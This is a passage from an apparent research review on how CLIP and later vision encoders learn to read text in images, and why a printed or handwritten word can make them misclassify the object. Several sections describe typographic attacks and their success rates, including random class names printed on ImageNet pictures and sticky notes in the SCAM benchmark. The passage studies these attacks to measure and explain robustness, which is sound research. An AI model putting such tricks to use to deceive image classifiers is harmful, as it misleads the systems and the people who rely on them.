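The second row is the best evidence that models learn to read from captions that repeat the words in the picture. That version of BLIP was trained on pictures that all contained text, but with captions that didn't repeat it. It did hardly better on TextVQA than the version trained on pictures without text.

The other rows show that selecting for text weakens performance on ordinary images. Choosing pictures with text raised TextVQA by 3.7 points over the random sample but lowered VQAv2 by 2.1. Choosing pairs that CLIP matches mainly by their text raised TextVQA by another 2 points but lowered retrieval of ordinary photographs by nearly 10. In the last row, both abilities are worse, apparently because a model that learns almost only from the text in pictures learns too little about the pictures themselves to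 answer questions about that text.

These results come from small training sets, and BLIP also learns by writing captions, so the exact size of the trade-off between reading and object recognition probably differs for CLIP. But when the number of training pairs is fixed, each pair that mainly teaches reading takes the place of one that could teach the model about objects.

Lin and colleagues then trained a larger CLIP model on pictures with almost no text in them. They removed every LAION-2B picture in which the program found text, kept only pairs with a high CLIP score and a high rating for visual quality, and deleted near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. On the single-word pictures, the resulting model's similarity score was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for CLIP and 66.6% for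 OpenCLIP.

CLIP had nearly four times as many training pairs as the new model, so the 10.7-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of removing text. On the 38 test datasets, the new model averaged 44.3%, slightly more than the 43.7% of a model that learned from 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect either, because the selection removed poor pictures as well as text. Still, the model shows that an encoder can recognise many objects with much less exposure to parrot captions.

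### How CLIP scores favour parrot captions

Many captions on the web have nothing to do with their pictures. Checking billions of pairs by hand is impossible, so LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter LAION-2B. It computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each picture and its caption, and discarded pairs below 0.28.

This filter favours parrot captions because CLIP can read. For example, a picture of a mug might have a similarity of 0.26 to its caption without the print, which is too low to pass, but pass if the print repeats a caption word and adds 0.037. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the pairs on the web have parrot captions, and the filter keeps 40% of these but only 20% of the others. Of every 1,000 pairs, it keeps 40 with parrot captions and 180 without, so the share with parrot captions rises from 10% to 18%.

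The next model learns from the selected pairs and gets more practice in reading. If someone then uses that model to select data, its scores may favour parrot captions even more. The first CLIP model learned to read from ordinary web captions without this loop, since Radford and colleagues collected its training pairs by searching for words in the accompanying text.

Lin and colleagues found that image-caption pairs with higher CLIP scores can be worse training data. They grouped LAION-2B pairs by how much the score changed when they painted the repeated words out of the images. Pairs whose score rose had averaged 0.326 before the painting, and a ResNet-50 trained on 3 million of them reached 12.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had averaged 0.380, but the model trained on them reached only 0.5%. Raising the score threshold to get better pairs would therefore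 keep a larger share of the second group.

CC12M offers a comparison because its collectors selected pairs by fixed rules, without CLIP:

| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures with text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words in the picture, exact match | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| Caption words in the picture, fuzzy match | 30.5% | 16.8% |
| Exact match, counting only pictures with text | 28.2% | 15.9% |

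Captions in CC12M repeat the text in the picture about half as often as captions in LAION, or less, as one would expect if CLIP's filter raises the share of parrot captions. But the two collections also differ in their other selection rules. Lin and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to count parrot captions among LAION's candidates before and after the filter, so how much of the repetition comes from the filter and how much from the web is unknown. A good part does come from the web, since CC12M's captions repeat text in the picture even though CLIP was not used to filter them.

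OpenCLIP's higher score on single-word pictures, 0.368 against CLIP's 0.317, also fits the loop but does not prove it. OpenCLIP learned from five times as many pairs, and quantity alone seems to matter. Of two models trained on unfiltered web data, the one with 128 million pairs scored 0.268, and the one with 1.28 billion scored 0.338, which is also higher than CLIP. These scores are raw similarities, which are an imperfect way to compare models because the similarity of a picture to an unrelated word can differ from model to model.

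### What CLIP could read in 2021

An encoder that learns to read from captions should be best at reading the kinds of text that web captions often repeat. CLIP's 2021 results largely fit this prediction.

CLIP did best on printed words. Radford and colleagues turned sentences from film reviews into pictures of text and trained a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe was right 80.5% of the time, so the embeddings must contain some information about what the words mean, not just their shapes. But simply averaging ready-made vectors for the typed words worked about as well, at 80%, and the best language models of the time exceeded 97%. CLIP's embeddings captured the general meaning of a sentence but probably little of its grammar.

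Lin and colleagues also suspect that CLIP reads word by word. In their tests with artificial pictures, long single words gave higher similarities than short ones, perhaps because long words are easier to tell apart. With two words in the picture, the similarity fell again when the text became very long.

CLIP was weaker at reading handwritten digits. On MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of single digits, zero-shot CLIP was right 88% of the time, which is worse than a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no pictures resembling these digits, which would explain the result. CLIP could read some handwriting, such as the note on the apple, but a name on a note is closer to what people photograph and describe than an isolated digit is. CLIP also had trouble with house numbers in blurry street photographs,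 getting the whole number right only about half the time.

With other writing systems, CLIP mostly recognised the script but not the meaning of the words. OpenAI researchers who examined its internal units found some that responded to words such as "merci" and "danke" much as they did to "thank you". Other units responded to Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing as a sign of a region, but the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. The training data can explain this too, because CLIP's captions were mostly English, and an English caption seldom repeats the characters on a Chinese sign.

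### Newer encoders

SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, belongs to a newer generation. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 10 billion images and 12 billion accompanying texts in 109 languages, with nine tenths of the data from English web pages. For the main loss, the model classifies every possible pairing in the batch by whether the picture and text belong together, instead of picking the best caption. Reading still lowers the loss. With the two mugs, an encoder that can't read must give the right and wrong pairings the same probability. Its loss is lowest when that probability is one half, which again gives $\ln 2$ per pairing.

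The recipe adds other tasks, including writing captions, which earlier work had found to improve reading. One variant keeps a picture's proportions instead of squeezing it into a square, which distorts letters. Tschannen and colleagues compared this variant with the standard version at matching pictures to texts, on sets that included documents, scientific figures and screenshots. The variant did better on most sets, especially with small pictures.

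Researchers now usually compare how well encoders read by connecting them to a language model and asking it questions about text in pictures. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with 70 encoders and three small language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They left each encoder unchanged and trained the language model and the connecting layers on the same data each time. The table shows some of their results with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The DocVQA test consists of questions about scanned documents.

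| Encoder | TextVQA | DocVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 32.6 | 14.2 | 61.2 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m/14, 224 pixels | 37.6 | 15.7 | 66.9 |
| SigLIP 2 So400m/14, 384 pixels | 46.6 | 24.6 | 67.9 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-G/16, 384 pixels | 50.3 | 24.6 | 68.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 59.1 |

DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions. It scored only 2 points lower than CLIP on general questions about photographs, but a third as high on questions about text. The other encoders in Yang and colleagues' results that learned without text, such as the original DINO, scored similarly low on TextVQA. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding for BLIP, although DINOv2 and CLIP also learned from different pictures. Yang and colleagues did not include a single-task classifier trained on ImageNet.

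SigLIP 2 scored 5 points higher than CLIP on TextVQA at the same picture size. Their training differs in so many ways that the gain has no single obvious cause. Larger pictures added another 9 points. In documents, they help by leaving more pixels for each line of text. A page with 50 lines has fewer than five pixels per line when the picture is 224 pixels high, which is too few for any encoder to read, and almost eight at 384 pixels. Adding more training pairs alone made less difference. The ViT-L/14 encoder of MetaCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP, scored 1 to 3 points higher on TextVQA after training on 2.5 billion pairs than after training on 400 million.

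These scores measure the whole system, so a single low score is weak evidence about the encoder. A SigLIP 2 encoder with 512-pixel pictures scored 45.5 on TextVQA with one small language model, Qwen2.5, but 12.1 with another, Qwen3. The encoder was the same, so Qwen3 must have failed to learn how to use its output. Even when an encoder preserves the shapes of letters, the language model may not be able to use the word. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which another network could turn the encoder's output back into a picture with the book title "Banksy in New York" clearly legible, but the language model answered a question about the book incorrectly.

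The language model and its training data also affect the scores. *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision* (2026) proposes an improved version of SigLIP 2 and uses the 512-pixel So400m encoder as its baseline. That encoder scored 47.3 on DocVQA in one set-up, 56.0 in another and 62.5 with the larger language model Qwen2.5-7B. In Yang and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 26.2. Encoders can therefore be compared only by scores from the same set-up.

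SigLIP 2 does not always read text better than older encoders. *Înțelegi Românește?* (2026), a study of models for Romanian whose title means "Do you understand Romanian?", compared CLIP, the first SigLIP and SigLIP 2 as encoders for the same kind of system. CLIP did far better than the other two on text and documents, even though SigLIP 2's training data cover 109 languages. The study conjectures that newer encoders learn to ignore fine visual detail in favour of general meaning, while transcribing text requires that detail, but its comparison of encoders does not test this explanation.

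## Which ingredient causes the confusion of word and object

Captions that repeat visible words teach CLIP to read, but a network could in principle read the word "iPod" on a note attached to an apple and still report an apple. Three features of CLIP's training could explain why it reports an iPod instead. First, its training pictures contain a lot of writing. Second, the captions it is trained to match often depend on the words in that writing. Third, a written word and the object it names can share a caption. The caption "an iPod" can accompany a photograph of the device or a picture of its printed name, and training moves both pictures towards the same text embedding.

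Reading and confusing are different properties of the embedding. Suppose that writing the name of class $c$ on a picture of class $y$ changes the image embedding from $u$ to $u + \delta$, leaving aside the rescaling to length 1. In zero-shot classification, this multiplies the odds of $c$ against $y$ by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (t_c - t_y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $t_c$ and $t_y$ are the embeddings of the two class descriptions. A network can read if $\delta$ differs reliably from one word to another. It confuses word and object only if $\delta$ also points more towards $t_c$ than towards $t_y$. If $\delta$ is at right angles to $t_c - t_y$, the embedding contains the word and the odds stay the same.

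### Printing the wrong class name on a picture

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP and ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the same misleading pictures. For each picture in ImageNet's validation set, they chose one of the 999 wrong classes at random and printed its name in eight places on the picture. The table's last column gives the percentage of pictures that each model assigned to the printed class.

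| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, with names | Chose the printed class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 76.1 | 68.7 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9 | 22.6 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet labels | 76.2 | 69.7 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-101, CLIP | 62.3 | 25.3 | 37.8 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet labels | 78.7 | 75.0 | 0.02 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4 | 45.1 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 80.1 | 0.02 |
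| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9 | 45.6 | 25.1 |

A network that cannot read will sometimes choose the printed class by accident. Because the class is random, the expected rate of such accidents is easy to calculate. With accuracy $a$ on the altered pictures and $K$ classes, it is

$$\frac{1-a}{K-1}$$

For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, this gives 0.313/999, or 0.03%, the rate Wang and colleagues measured. The other three ImageNet classifiers also match their accident rates. The printed names lower these classifiers' accuracy by 4 to 7 points, probably by covering parts of the object and adding an unusual pattern, but the wrong answers are no more likely than chance to be the object named. For CLIP's ResNet-50, the accident rate would be 0.08%, and the measured rate is about 500 times higher.

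The same holds when the writing lowers accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, four printed copies of a wrong class name reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to 13.9%, little better than guessing. It chose the printed class 8.2% of the time, slightly less than the 9.6% expected by chance. CLIP's ResNet-50 chose the printed class 99.4% of the time.

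Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP having learned to respond to both the picture and the written name of a concept. That is plausible, but their comparison can't isolate this cause, because the ImageNet classifiers differ from CLIP in all three ingredients. Their training images contained less writing, their labels didn't depend on it, and they never learned to read. The exact wording of the class descriptions seems to matter little. When the researchers replaced the manually written descriptions with automatically learned ones, the rate for ResNet-50 rose from 40.4% to 44.9%.

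The design of the encoder matters too. The CLIP models learned from the same captions with the same loss, yet their rates range from 13% for ViT-B/32 to 50% for the largest ResNet in the test. *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark of 1,162 photographs with misleading words in real scenes, also reports that both training data and architecture affect how easily such words mislead a model. A shared target may therefore explain why models confuse a word with its object, but not how often they do so.

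### Web pictures without captions

If text in the training pictures were enough to cause the confusion, a network trained on the same pictures without their captions should show it too. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on two billion web pictures from the MetaCLIP collection, and trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same pictures with captions. The pictures therefore cannot account for any difference between the two kinds of model.

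Most of the caption-free networks, called Web-DINO, use the DINOv2 method. The network receives altered views of one picture, such as two different crops, and learns to give them matching vectors. This training includes no information about what words mean. But letters help distinguish one picture from another, so preserving them can help the network match the views. A second method, MAE, trains a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, including any hidden letters. In both methods, the training target therefore depends on the shapes of the letters.

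To measure reading, Fan and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, as Yang and colleagues did, but they used a larger one, Llama-3 8B. The table shows the results for encoders with two billion parameters. ChartQA contains questions about charts, and OCRBench combines several kinds of reading tasks. The last column is the average score on four tests of general questions about pictures.

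| Encoder and training pictures | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | DocVQA | General |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, all pictures, with captions | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 | 72.2 |
| Web-DINO, all pictures | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 72.8 |
| Web-DINO, pictures with text (50.3%) | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 73.0 |
| Web-DINO, charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 | 70.7 |

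When trained on the same pictures, CLIP reads text better than Web-DINO. The difference is small on TextVQA but large on OCRBench, where Web-DINO's score is less than half of CLIP's. Training Web-DINO on pictures with more text closes most of the gap. All four encoders processed two billion examples, so the one in the last row processed each of its roughly 26 million pictures about 77 times. It beats CLIP on three of the four reading tests but scores two points lower on general questions than Web-DINO trained on all pictures.

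Caption-free encoders also read better with more training. A Web-DINO encoder with seven billion parameters, trained on eight billion examples, averaged 39.4 on the four reading tests, compared with 37.3 for a large MetaCLIP encoder at the same picture size. The published DINOv2 encoder, smaller and trained on different pictures, averaged 21.2. Encoders trained on ImageNet scored lower than those trained on web pictures and didn't improve when Fan and colleagues made them larger. The poor reading of earlier caption-free encoders therefore came largely from their training pictures and scale.

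BLIP, by contrast, hardly learned to read from pictures with text when the captions never repeated that text. One likely reason is that BLIP's captions didn't require it to preserve the letters, while Web-DINO's target comes from the picture itself, including the letters. Another is scale, since BLIP had only 3 million pictures. Together, the results suggest that a network learns to read when its target depends on the letters, whether or not that target is a caption.

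However, "reading" here only requires the encoder to preserve the letters well enough for the language model to recognise the word, whose meaning the language model has already learned. In the notation above, the scores show that $\delta$ differs from word to word, but not whether the word "apple" moves the image embedding towards the embeddings of photographs of apples.

A test with misleading words would show this, but Fan and colleagues' main experiments do not include one, and nobody seems to have published one for any other caption-free encoder. CLIP's usual test does not work for Web-DINO, which has no text encoder to turn class names into class vectors, so a tester would first have to train a linear classifier on labelled photographs.

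The outcome is hard to predict because caption-free training may also tie some words to objects. If one crop of a market photograph shows a sign reading "apples" and another shows the fruit, the DINOv2 method gives the two crops matching vectors. Over billions of pictures, this could create a weak form of the shared target. Fan and colleagues found that the relationships between Web-DINO's vectors for pictures grew more similar to the relationships between a language model's vectors for their captions, especially with more training examples, but this result concerns whole pictures and doesn't measure the effect of a printed word. A caption-free encoder might therefore choose the printed class more often than chance, though probably much less often than CLIP, since most things in photographs have no sign naming them.

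### Separate outputs for words and objects

Brain researchers have built networks that learn both to read and to recognise objects, with different outputs for words and objects. Literate people have a patch of cortex called the visual word form area, which responds more to written words than to other things. In *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked whether a simple model could explain how this area develops.

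Researchers first trained a convolutional network to recognise pictures and then taught it 1,000 written words in varying positions, sizes, fonts and cases. According to *CNN accounting for emergence of specific region underlying orthographic coding* (2021), a summary from CEA, the French research organisation behind the work, a restricted set of units came to respond selectively to written words. Disabling these units specifically impaired reading. In some versions, the researchers connected only part of the last hidden layer to the word outputs, to imitate a brain region with special links to the language areas. These versions matched that region's properties particularly well.

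In a follow-up, *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) started with CORnet-Z, a small network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They added 1,000 outputs for words and continued training it on both ImageNet and words. For comparison, they gave other copies of the network the same amount of extra training on ImageNet alone. In the layer before the output, the copies without words had about 4 units that responded more strongly to writing than to things such as faces and objects, while the copies that learned words had between 40 and 100.

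Most of these units encode spelling by responding to particular letters in particular places, counted from the beginning or end of the word. In a network that learned English and French words, nearly all the units selective for one language also responded to the other, as one would expect, since the two languages share an alphabet. The units that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP are quite different. One responds to the colour yellow and also to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

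Learning words barely affected the network's ability to recognise objects. Accuracy on ImageNet was 36.8% before word training and 36.4% after, a difference no larger than the variation between copies of the network, and the French network recognised 88.2% of its words. CORnet-Z is small and a weak classifier by modern standards, but it had enough capacity for both tasks.

If one softmax covers all 2,000 outputs, words and objects still compete, because any probability assigned to a word is no longer available for an object. The model could then label an apple with an "iPod" note as "the word iPod", which correctly describes the note without identifying the pictured object as a music player.

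Training gives such a network no reason to make the second mistake. For a picture of a printed word with features $h$, a step of gradient descent changes the weight vector $w_k$ of each object class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = -\eta\, p_k h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $p_k$ the probability the network gave to that object. The step lowers the scores of all objects for this picture, including the one that the word names. CLIP's loss does the opposite when the caption names the printed word, because the text embedding that it pulls towards the picture is also the one that represents the object.

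This argument is an inference from the loss. The training pictures showed either an ordinary ImageNet scene or a word on a plain background, so the experiments do not show how the object outputs change when a misleading word lies on top of an object. The network also learned only 1,000 words, far fewer than CLIP encounters.

### A network that writes captions

CLIP's contrastive loss isn't the only way to give a word and an object the same target. OpenAI also had an early variant of CLIP that learned to generate captions. For a picture $x$ with a caption of words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, its loss has the form

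$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

The network has to produce the word "apple" both for a picture of the fruit and for a picture of a label bearing that word, if the caption repeats it. Both cases raise the score of the same output, even though training doesn't compare the caption with others in the batch.

Goh and colleagues found that the internal features of this variant were similar to those of the contrastive model. If that is right, the contrastive comparison is not what creates units that respond to both a thing and its name. The evidence is thin, because it is a brief remark with no count of units and no test with misleading words. Still, the finding fits the idea that the caption matters more than the form of the loss.

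The opposite case would be a network with a language target but almost no writing in its pictures. The 2025 study *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* comes close. It took a ResNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further to produce language embeddings. The researchers then showed the network faces, bodies, places and words to find which units respond most to each category. This test can locate units that respond to writing, but it can't determine whether the written word "dog" pushes the network's output towards dogs.

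### Comparing the set-ups

| Training | Target depends on the letters | Word and object share a target | Reads | Ties the word to the object | Tested with misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | Hardly | No | No | No | Yes; chose the printed class no more often than by accident |
| Web pictures without captions | Yes, on their shapes | At most weakly | Yes, with a language model attached | Unknown | No test found |
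| Separate object and word outputs | Yes | No | Yes, 1,000 words | Probably not | No |
| Captions, generated word by word | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | No test reported |
| Captions, contrastive (CLIP) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; chose the printed class for 13% to 50% of pictures |

A network needs writing in its training pictures to learn to read, but that writing can't explain the confusion by itself, since networks trained on such pictures without having to tell words apart learn at most to treat writing as a pattern. It is harder to compare a network that only reads with one whose target also joins the word to the object. The separate-output networks are the best evidence that reading does not have to produce the confusion, because they learned both to read and to recognize objects, and their reading units encode letters. CLIP and its caption-writing variant have a shared target,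 and both seem to have units that respond to a thing and its name.

The shared target is therefore the most likely cause of the confusion, but no experiment has varied it alone. CORnet-Z is far smaller than CLIP and learned words on blank backgrounds. Web-DINO is large enough and was trained on suitable pictures, but it has not been tested on misleading words. The two rows with results on misleading words differ in every ingredient.

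It is also unclear whether the confusion arises in the image encoder or in the comparison with text. Suppose CLIP's image encoder represented the object iPod and the written word "iPod" along perpendicular directions. The text embedding could lie halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. Zero-shot CLIP would then confuse the two even though its image encoder separated them, while a classifier trained only on photographs of objects could learn to use the object's direction alone. The units that respond to both suggest that the encoder merges them at least partly, but Wang and colleagues' results do not show how much, because all the class vectors in their CLIP models came from text.

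Fan and colleagues trained CLIP and Web-DINO at the same size on the same pictures, so their encoders would allow a much better controlled experiment. One could add the same kind of linear classifier to both, train it on photographs without added text, and then print random class names on the test pictures. If CLIP chose the printed class far more often than Web-DINO, the captions would be responsible, since neither classifier would use text embeddings. If both chose it about as often as they would by accident, the confusion would come mainly from using text embeddings as class vectors.

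*Less is More* (2023) makes the test harder by printing the name of the class that CLIP most easily confuses with the correct one. But a network that cannot read would also choose that class fairly often, because the objects look alike. With random names, the rate at which such a network would pick the printed name by chance is known in advance, so the test would detect even a weak link between words and objects.

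## How a written word changes the answer, and how often

CLIP's softmax turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability, so a written word can change the answer by moving the image embedding only slightly.

### From a small shift to a confident error

In this invented example, a photograph of an apple has a cosine similarity of 0.28 to "A photo of an apple" and 0.20 to "A photo of an iPod", and there are no other classes. CLIP multiplies similarities by a scale factor of $1/\tau = 100$ before the softmax, so the probability of apple is

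$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(0.28-0.20)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} \approx 99.97\%$$

Someone then sticks a note with the word "iPod" on the apple. The similarity to the apple description falls to 0.26, and the similarity to the iPod description rises to 0.32. The probability of iPod is now

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(0.32-0.26)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6}} \approx 99.8\%$$

Neither similarity changed by more than 0.12, but the odds of iPod against apple rose by a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. The answer changes from apple to iPod once the note shifts the difference between the two similarities by 0.08. After a shift of 0.05, apple still has a probability of 95%, and after 0.11, iPod has 95%. Only a narrow range of shifts leaves the model unsure, so its confidence can be high even when the picture contains a conflict.

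Real similarity scores can be this close together. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) compared the name of a household object with CLIP's embeddings of objects in a simulated home. The right object scored 0.28 to 0.30, and the others scored 0.17 to 0.25.

With more classes, the softmax spreads the probability more widely, but a written word can still give most of it to one class. In an example from Goh and colleagues, CLIP gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% for a photograph of a Chihuahua, and the nine most likely classes were all dogs. After the researchers printed "pizza" on the picture eight times, pizza rose to 83.7% and Chihuahua fell to 1.5%. Pretzel and broccoli also entered the top four, which suggests that the word moved the embedding towards food in general, not just towards pizza.

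### Printed words on ImageNet pictures

Goh and colleagues put handwritten labels on several everyday objects, which often changed CLIP's answer. To measure how often, they printed a text on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, always in the same font and eight positions. The text changed about 7 to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the model chose the target class for the altered image but not for the original. The model classified 74.2% of the unaltered images correctly.

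| Printed text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers selected texts they expected to work, so these rates are not typical. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for internal units that respond to particular writing, and "shark" by searching the class names for short, effective words. Wang and colleagues printed randomly chosen class names instead and measured rates between 13% and 50%.

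A word can mislead CLIP through an association, since none of the four texts is the full name of its class. One unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to the written words "price" and "cheap" and to the dollar sign. The unit for waste containers responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage".

Wang and colleagues' results left open whether the confusion arises in the image encoder or only in the comparison with text. The rates come from linear probes on CLIP's features. These probes don't use text embeddings, but the written words still changed their answers, so the image encoder must represent the word "meow" partly by features that a probe can learn to use for Siamese cats.

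Some of the words may have another explanation. Real waste containers often have "trash" or "waste" printed on them, so a probe could learn that association from the ImageNet photographs alone. This is less likely for "meow", which rarely appears as text in photographs of cats. Testing randomly chosen words would give stronger evidence.

### Colour words and the Stroop effect

People are also sensitive to misleading words. In the Stroop effect, which the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop described in 1935, people are slower to name the colour of the ink a word appears in if the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink.

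When Goh and colleagues used zero-shot classification to have CLIP choose the colour in pictures of this kind, it made errors at a very high rate. They note that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot take longer over a difficult picture. It performs the same number of calculations for every picture, so any conflict between word and colour has to show up in the answer.

The comparison with people is loose, since a person in a Stroop test knows to ignore the word, while CLIP only receives a list of colour names to match with the picture. Web captions often repeat the words in a picture, so "red" is a plausible caption for the word "red" in blue letters. Some of CLIP's errors may therefore be reasonable answers to an ambiguous question.

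### Whether related words interfere more

Psychologists have found a similar effect with pictures of objects. People take longer to name a picture of a dog when an unrelated word such as "chair" appears on it, and longer still when the word is related, such as "cat". The usual explanation is that seeing a picture and reading a word activate the same store of meanings, and that similar meanings are harder to choose between than unrelated ones.

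In *Language-biased image classification* (2022), Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues tested whether related words also have a stronger effect on CLIP. They took 274 pictures from two studies of human vision and printed 150 different words on each, one per copy, which gave 41,100 pictures. Twelve of the words named general categories such as "animal", and the other 138 named specific things such as "dog". CLIP's ViT-B/32 then chose a name for each picture from either the general or the specific names. The table shows how often adding a word changed the model's choice.

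| Names to choose from | Printed word | Choice changed |
|---|---|---:|
| General | General | 92.8% |
| Specific | Specific | 74.0% |
| Specific | General | 41.2% |
| General | Specific | 28.3% |

In the last two rows, the printed word is not among the labels that CLIP can choose. Some of the new labels were still related to the word, so CLIP doesn't only match a printed word to the identical label. But these rates count every change of label, and some changes may have happened only because the letters cover part of the picture.

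Lemesle and colleagues measured how closely the printed word was related to CLIP's original label for the picture. They used Word2Vec, an older language model that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The similarities were distributed in much the same way whether or not the word had changed the label. Similarity in spelling made no difference either. Five other CLIP image encoders gave the same result.

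Lemesle and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder represents the meaning of a written word differently from the meaning of a picture, which seems to contradict Goh and colleagues' finding of units that respond to both. However, a simple calculation shows that Lemesle and colleagues' result would also be expected if words and pictures shared a representation completely.

Suppose that a picture of class $y$ adds $b\,t_y$ to the image embedding and the written name of class $c$ adds $a\,t_c$, where $t_y$ and $t_c$ are the embeddings of the two class descriptions. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the word and the picture, and $s = t_y \cdot t_c$ measures how related the two classes are. Leaving aside the rest of the embedding, the similarity to $c$ exceeds the similarity to $y$ by

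$$(b\,t_y + a\,t_c)\cdot(t_c - t_y) = (a-b)(1-s)$$

The model answers with the written word whenever $a$ is larger than $b$, however closely related the two classes are. On a picture of a dog, changing the answer to "cat" takes a smaller shift in the embedding than changing it to "chair", because a dog already resembles a cat. But the word "cat" also moves the embedding closer to "dog" than the word "chair" does, and the two effects cancel, so a count of changed labels would show no effect of relatedness.

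The size of the difference, $(a-b)(1-s)$, does shrink when the classes are more alike. This size may be a better counterpart to human response times, since people tend to answer more slowly when a choice is close. Real embeddings are more complicated than this formula, but it shows that Lemesle and colleagues' count cannot distinguish shared from separate representations.

Lemesle and colleagues also measured how similar the embeddings of 156 pictures were to each other before and after printing the same word on all of them. The word made all the embeddings more alike, but pictures of the same general category still formed groups. The pattern was similar for "animal" and "person", whereas they had expected "animal" to affect pictures of animals differently from other pictures if the representation were shared. This evidence is also weak, because adding the same vector to every embedding makes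 them all more alike whatever the vector represents, and could hide a smaller effect on one category.

The pictures whose labels changed had, on average, a lower probability for their original label than those whose labels stayed the same. This is consistent with the written word causing small shifts, since a small shift is more likely to change the label when the model was already uncertain.

### How the class descriptions change the result

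"A photo of a dog" could describe a picture of a dog or a picture of the word "dog". Lemesle and colleagues therefore tried descriptions that specify which one. When both the printed words and the choices were specific names, labels changed for 74% of the pictures with the original description. This fell to 63 to 70% with descriptions that referred to the picture behind the word, and rose to 78 to 88% with descriptions that referred to the word.

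The rate fell to 35% when every description also named the word printed on the picture. For a picture with the word "dog" on it, the choices would include "the word dog over a picture of a cat" and "the word dog over a picture of a chair". The printed word raises the similarity to every choice by roughly the same amount, so most of its effect cancels in the softmax.

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found something similar with 500 ImageNet pictures. They first gave CLIP two choices, "an image of" the object and "an image of" the printed word. They report that adding choices that described an object with the word written on top of it raised accuracy by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one.

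Both results show that the image embedding often still contains information about the object when ordinary zero-shot classification gives the wrong answer. The method is a limited remedy because the person writing the descriptions has to know which words appear in the picture.

CLIP's image encoder never receives the class descriptions, so they can't change what it attends to. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless explain their result by a shift in the encoder's attention, based on heatmaps that highlight the cat for the text "cat" and the printed letters for the text "dog". These heatmaps show which parts of the picture account for its similarity to each description.

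### Handwritten notes in real photographs

Printing words across a picture is convenient but artificial, so for *SCAM*, nine people used nine different phones to photograph real objects in homes, shops and streets. Next to each object they placed a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase written by hand. For example, a clock had a note that read "taxi". The 1,162 photographs show 660 different kinds of objects and 206 different words or phrases, including traffic terms such as "no left turn".

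The researchers made two more versions of each photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they put the same word back in a computer font. Comparing the three versions separates the effect of the word from any effect of the note.

Each model then chose between the object and the word on the note, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and printed text by 36. The table shows some of the results in percent.

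| Model and training data | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 96.5 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 99.1 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| ViT-B/16 SigLIP, WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

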